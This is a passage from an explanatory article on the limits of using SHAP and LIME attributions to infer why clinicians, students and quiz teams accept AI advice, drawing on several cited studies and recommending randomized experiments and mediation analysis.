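| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
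|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 14–15 of 76 | 19–25 of 187 | 17–25 of 236 |
| Right advice accepted | 77–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13–14% | 20–26% | 36–53% |

Across all disagreements, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 14 percentage points less often than junior residents. When the AI was right, the difference was only about 3 to 7 points. Much of the professors' apparent reluctance therefore came from having more wrong advice to reject and rejecting it more reliably.

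Professors still accepted correct advice less often than senior residents, by about 12 to 16 percentage points, but the difficulty of the photographs could explain some of that gap. A photograph that an experienced doctor gets wrong is probably hard, and she may not recognise the right answer even when she sees it. Residents also get easier photographs wrong, and the AI's answer to those may look obvious once they see it.

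There were only three professors, so one unusually stubborn or careful person could have changed their average considerably. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics don't account for differences between individual clinicians.

Some of the acceptance may not have been a response to the AI either. Among assessments in which the clinician and the AI had both been right, the clinician switched to a wrong diagnosis three months later in 33, or about 4 per cent. The researchers attribute this to ordinary variation in a person's judgements. The same variation could have moved some clinicians towards the AI's diagnosis.

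### Attributions as facts about the data

Many researchers read SHAP charts as evidence about the world outside the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers in business research that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5 per cent of the papers, and 16.1 per cent of those in leading journals, treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. In one paper they cite, the researchers took SHAP values to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer.

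To test how often this works, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, using formulas they wrote. They varied the number of inputs, how strongly the inputs were correlated, and how many non-linear terms and interactions the formula contained. For each dataset, they trained several types of model, chose the most accurate, and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

They scored the explanations on direction and strength. To score direction, they changed one input, kept the others fixed and checked whether the input's attribution implied a change in the same direction as the change in the true outcome. To score strength, they ranked the inputs by average attribution and compared this ranking with the one they got by applying the same method to the true formula.

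On average, both methods scored well. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare with, so they can't easily tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

The explanations matched the true formula better when the model was more accurate. An extra five percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by about 0.10 on average. They matched it less well when inputs were correlated and, to a lesser extent, when the formula had non-linear terms and interactions. Accuracy alone was not enough, because models with similar accuracy ranked the inputs differently, as in the earlier studies of retrained models. In one dataset, the same input ranked first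 in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

Wang and colleagues found that this disagreement is a useful warning. When the ten best models for a dataset ranked the inputs similarly, the ranking was usually closer to the truth. Agreement correlated with the strength score at 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. For direction, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no help in judging whether the ranking was right.

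This check would not help with the seniority example. Ten models without confidence as an input would all use rank in its place, so their explanations would agree and all be misleading. The simulations seem to have given the models every input that affected the outcome, which surveys of real people can't do. The strength test also uses SHAP to define the true ranking, so it doesn't test whether Shapley values are the right measure of importance.

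Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. For the ear clinic, a large attribution to seniority would be a good reason to ask what differs between professors and residents.

### Fifty-five students and five possible advisers

Published analyses of AI acceptance often go further. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* (Shi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,024 physicians and used explainable machine learning to try to identify "key determinants" and "underlying mechanisms". But when a survey asks everything at once, a physician may rate AI as useful because she already uses it, rather than use it because she finds it useful.

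A smaller study shows how weak the model behind such a chart can be. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations, such as wanting to know when someone invented the light bulb or wanting revenge. For three situations in which the chatbot was popular, the researchers trained models to predict who would choose it. SHAP associated lower trust in priests, peers and adults with a higher predicted chance of choosing the chatbot.

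Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas interpret this as "deferred trust", a cognitive mechanism by which distrust of people redirects reliance towards AI. They describe the models' performance as strong, citing average precision scores of 0.86 to 0.88. Other measures are much less impressive:

| | Situation 24 | Situation 26 | Situation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
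| Accuracy | 61% | 63% | 71% |
| Approximate accuracy of always guessing "chatbot" | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random student who chose the chatbot than to a random student who didn't, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The bottom row is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that about four in five students chose the chatbot in each situation. Because most students made that choice, even random scores would reach an average precision of about 0.81.

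SHAP can explain a model that barely beats guessing as exactly as it explains a good one. Here, the chart mostly describes patterns that didn't help much in predicting other students' choices. A separate model, which predicted which students were in the group that chose AI most, did better, with an AUC of 0.74. Even so, students who distrust priests may differ from the others in religion, upbringing or many other ways. The researchers call their study exploratory and ask for replications with larger samples, though its title is less cautious.

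*Telemedicine use among physicians in the German outpatient sector* handles a similar problem more carefully. Its model of who uses telemedicine had an AUC of 0.53, and the researchers treat the SHAP results only as a source of hypotheses.

Better prediction doesn't show what causes people to accept AI. In *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, models predicted willingness to adopt language models with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 among health care professionals and 0.93 to 0.96 among patients and caregivers. These are good scores, but a model can predict willingness from an attitude that is just another sign of it rather than a cause.

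The mistake matters in practice if someone acts on the chart. *A study on promoting AI learning and usage behaviors* describes a web system that predicts how well a student will learn and use AI and displays the main factors behind the prediction. The researchers offer the system to teachers as a guide for personalized interventions. If it shows that a student has little experience with AI devices, giving her more practice might help, but the survey didn't test that.

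Some researchers remove groups of inputs and retrain the model to see how much its predictions depend on them. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) does this with a model of young adults' trust in self-driving cars. The method is useful, but researchers can remove only inputs they measured, so it would not have revealed the role of confidence in the ear clinic.

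### Which explanations quiz teams followed

Features of an explanation, like features of a person, can be proxies for other causes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. For some questions, each team first agreed on an answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

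The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations, from length to the quality of the reasoning. For each feature, they fitted one simple model to predict whether the AI was right and another to predict whether the team selected its answer. The percentages show how often a single feature predicted each result correctly:

| Feature of the explanation | AI's answer was right | Team selected the answer |
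|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | – |
| Coherent reasoning | 72% | – |
| Presence of quotations | – | 70% |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | – | 66% |
| Words shared with the question | – | 63% |

The dashes mark results that Gor and colleagues don't emphasize. Only one feature, grounding in evidence, was among the six best predictors of both.

The table suggests that teams looked for the wrong signs of a good answer. But each model used only one feature, so the apparent effect of quotations may be due to something else. An AI that quoted the question may also have written more clearly, shown higher confidence or given an answer that the team already found plausible. With 57 features, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance if none of them mattered.

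Recordings of the teams' discussions suggest another cause. When teams revised an answer with the AIs' help, they cited agreement between AIs in 54.8 per cent of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0 per cent, and the explanations in only 4.4 per cent. People can't always report what influenced them, but quotations probably weren't a major reason for most choices.

Gor and colleagues recommend that developers base explanations on specific evidence, partly because teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited clues from the question. They also say that their findings on explanations are correlational. If developers added quotations to every explanation, including those for wrong answers, teams might follow more bad advice or learn to ignore quotations.

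### Finding out what causes acceptance

To learn whether quotations cause acceptance, researchers could show every team the same answer and randomly choose which teams also see quotations. Gor and colleagues call for experiments of this kind. At the ear clinic, researchers could randomly add a confidence score or heatmap to the AI's diagnosis. Each photograph would appear both with and without the score or heatmap, so differences between cases could not explain the result. Researchers could also randomize whether the displayed diagnosis was right, to see whether the score or heatmap helped clinicians reject mistakes.

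Researchers can't randomly assign doctors to be professors or residents, but they can ask each doctor how confident they are before showing the advice. In the invented example, they would find that confident professors and confident residents accept advice equally often. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) defines acceptance as Yi and colleagues do, using only cases in which the person and the AI first disagree. It compares people with high and low confidence separately for right and wrong advice. This matters because greater confidence could protect people from the AI's mistakes but also make them ignore its good advice.

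Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose seniority does make doctors more confident. In the example, the share of confident cases is 40 percentage points higher among professors, and confidence lowers acceptance by 40 points:

indirect effect = 0.40 × (−40 points) = −16 points

This equals the whole difference between 82 and 66 per cent, so no direct effect of seniority remains. The simple multiplication works because confidence has the same effect on professors and residents. For the result to describe causes, four further assumptions have to hold:

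- No unmeasured factor affects both seniority and confidence.
- No unmeasured factor affects both seniority and acceptance.
- No unmeasured factor affects both confidence and acceptance.
- Seniority doesn't change anything else that in turn affects both confidence and acceptance.

If an experiment randomly assigns doctors to different versions of the display, the first two assumptions hold for the display, but the third can still fail. A very clear photograph may make a doctor confident and also let her see that the AI's diagnosis is wrong, so she rejects it. Making her more confident about a blurred photograph might then have no effect on whether she accepts the diagnosis. Researchers could test this by randomizing confidence as well, for example by telling some doctors how well they had done on a practice set.

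Records of what people do while deciding can rule out some causes of their decisions. If a doctor's eyes never rest on an explanation, its content can't have persuaded her. The same is true of the three nurse schedulers in the earlier experiment who had not noticed the explanations. Looking at an explanation is weaker evidence about its effect, because doctors who already doubt the advice may look longer. Researchers can use models of how people read charts, such as CoAX, to form hypotheses about what happens between looking and deciding, but they still have to test those hypotheses by changing the chart.

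Behaviour can be a result of trust rather than its cause. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses changes in a worker's behaviour to predict which of two robot movements the worker prefers. The researchers propose using SHAP values to weight these behaviours in a continuous trust score, which the robot would use to adapt its movements. Suppose a worker steps back when she distrusts the robot. If the robot then chose movements that left her no room to step back, the trust score could rise even though she trusted the robot no more.
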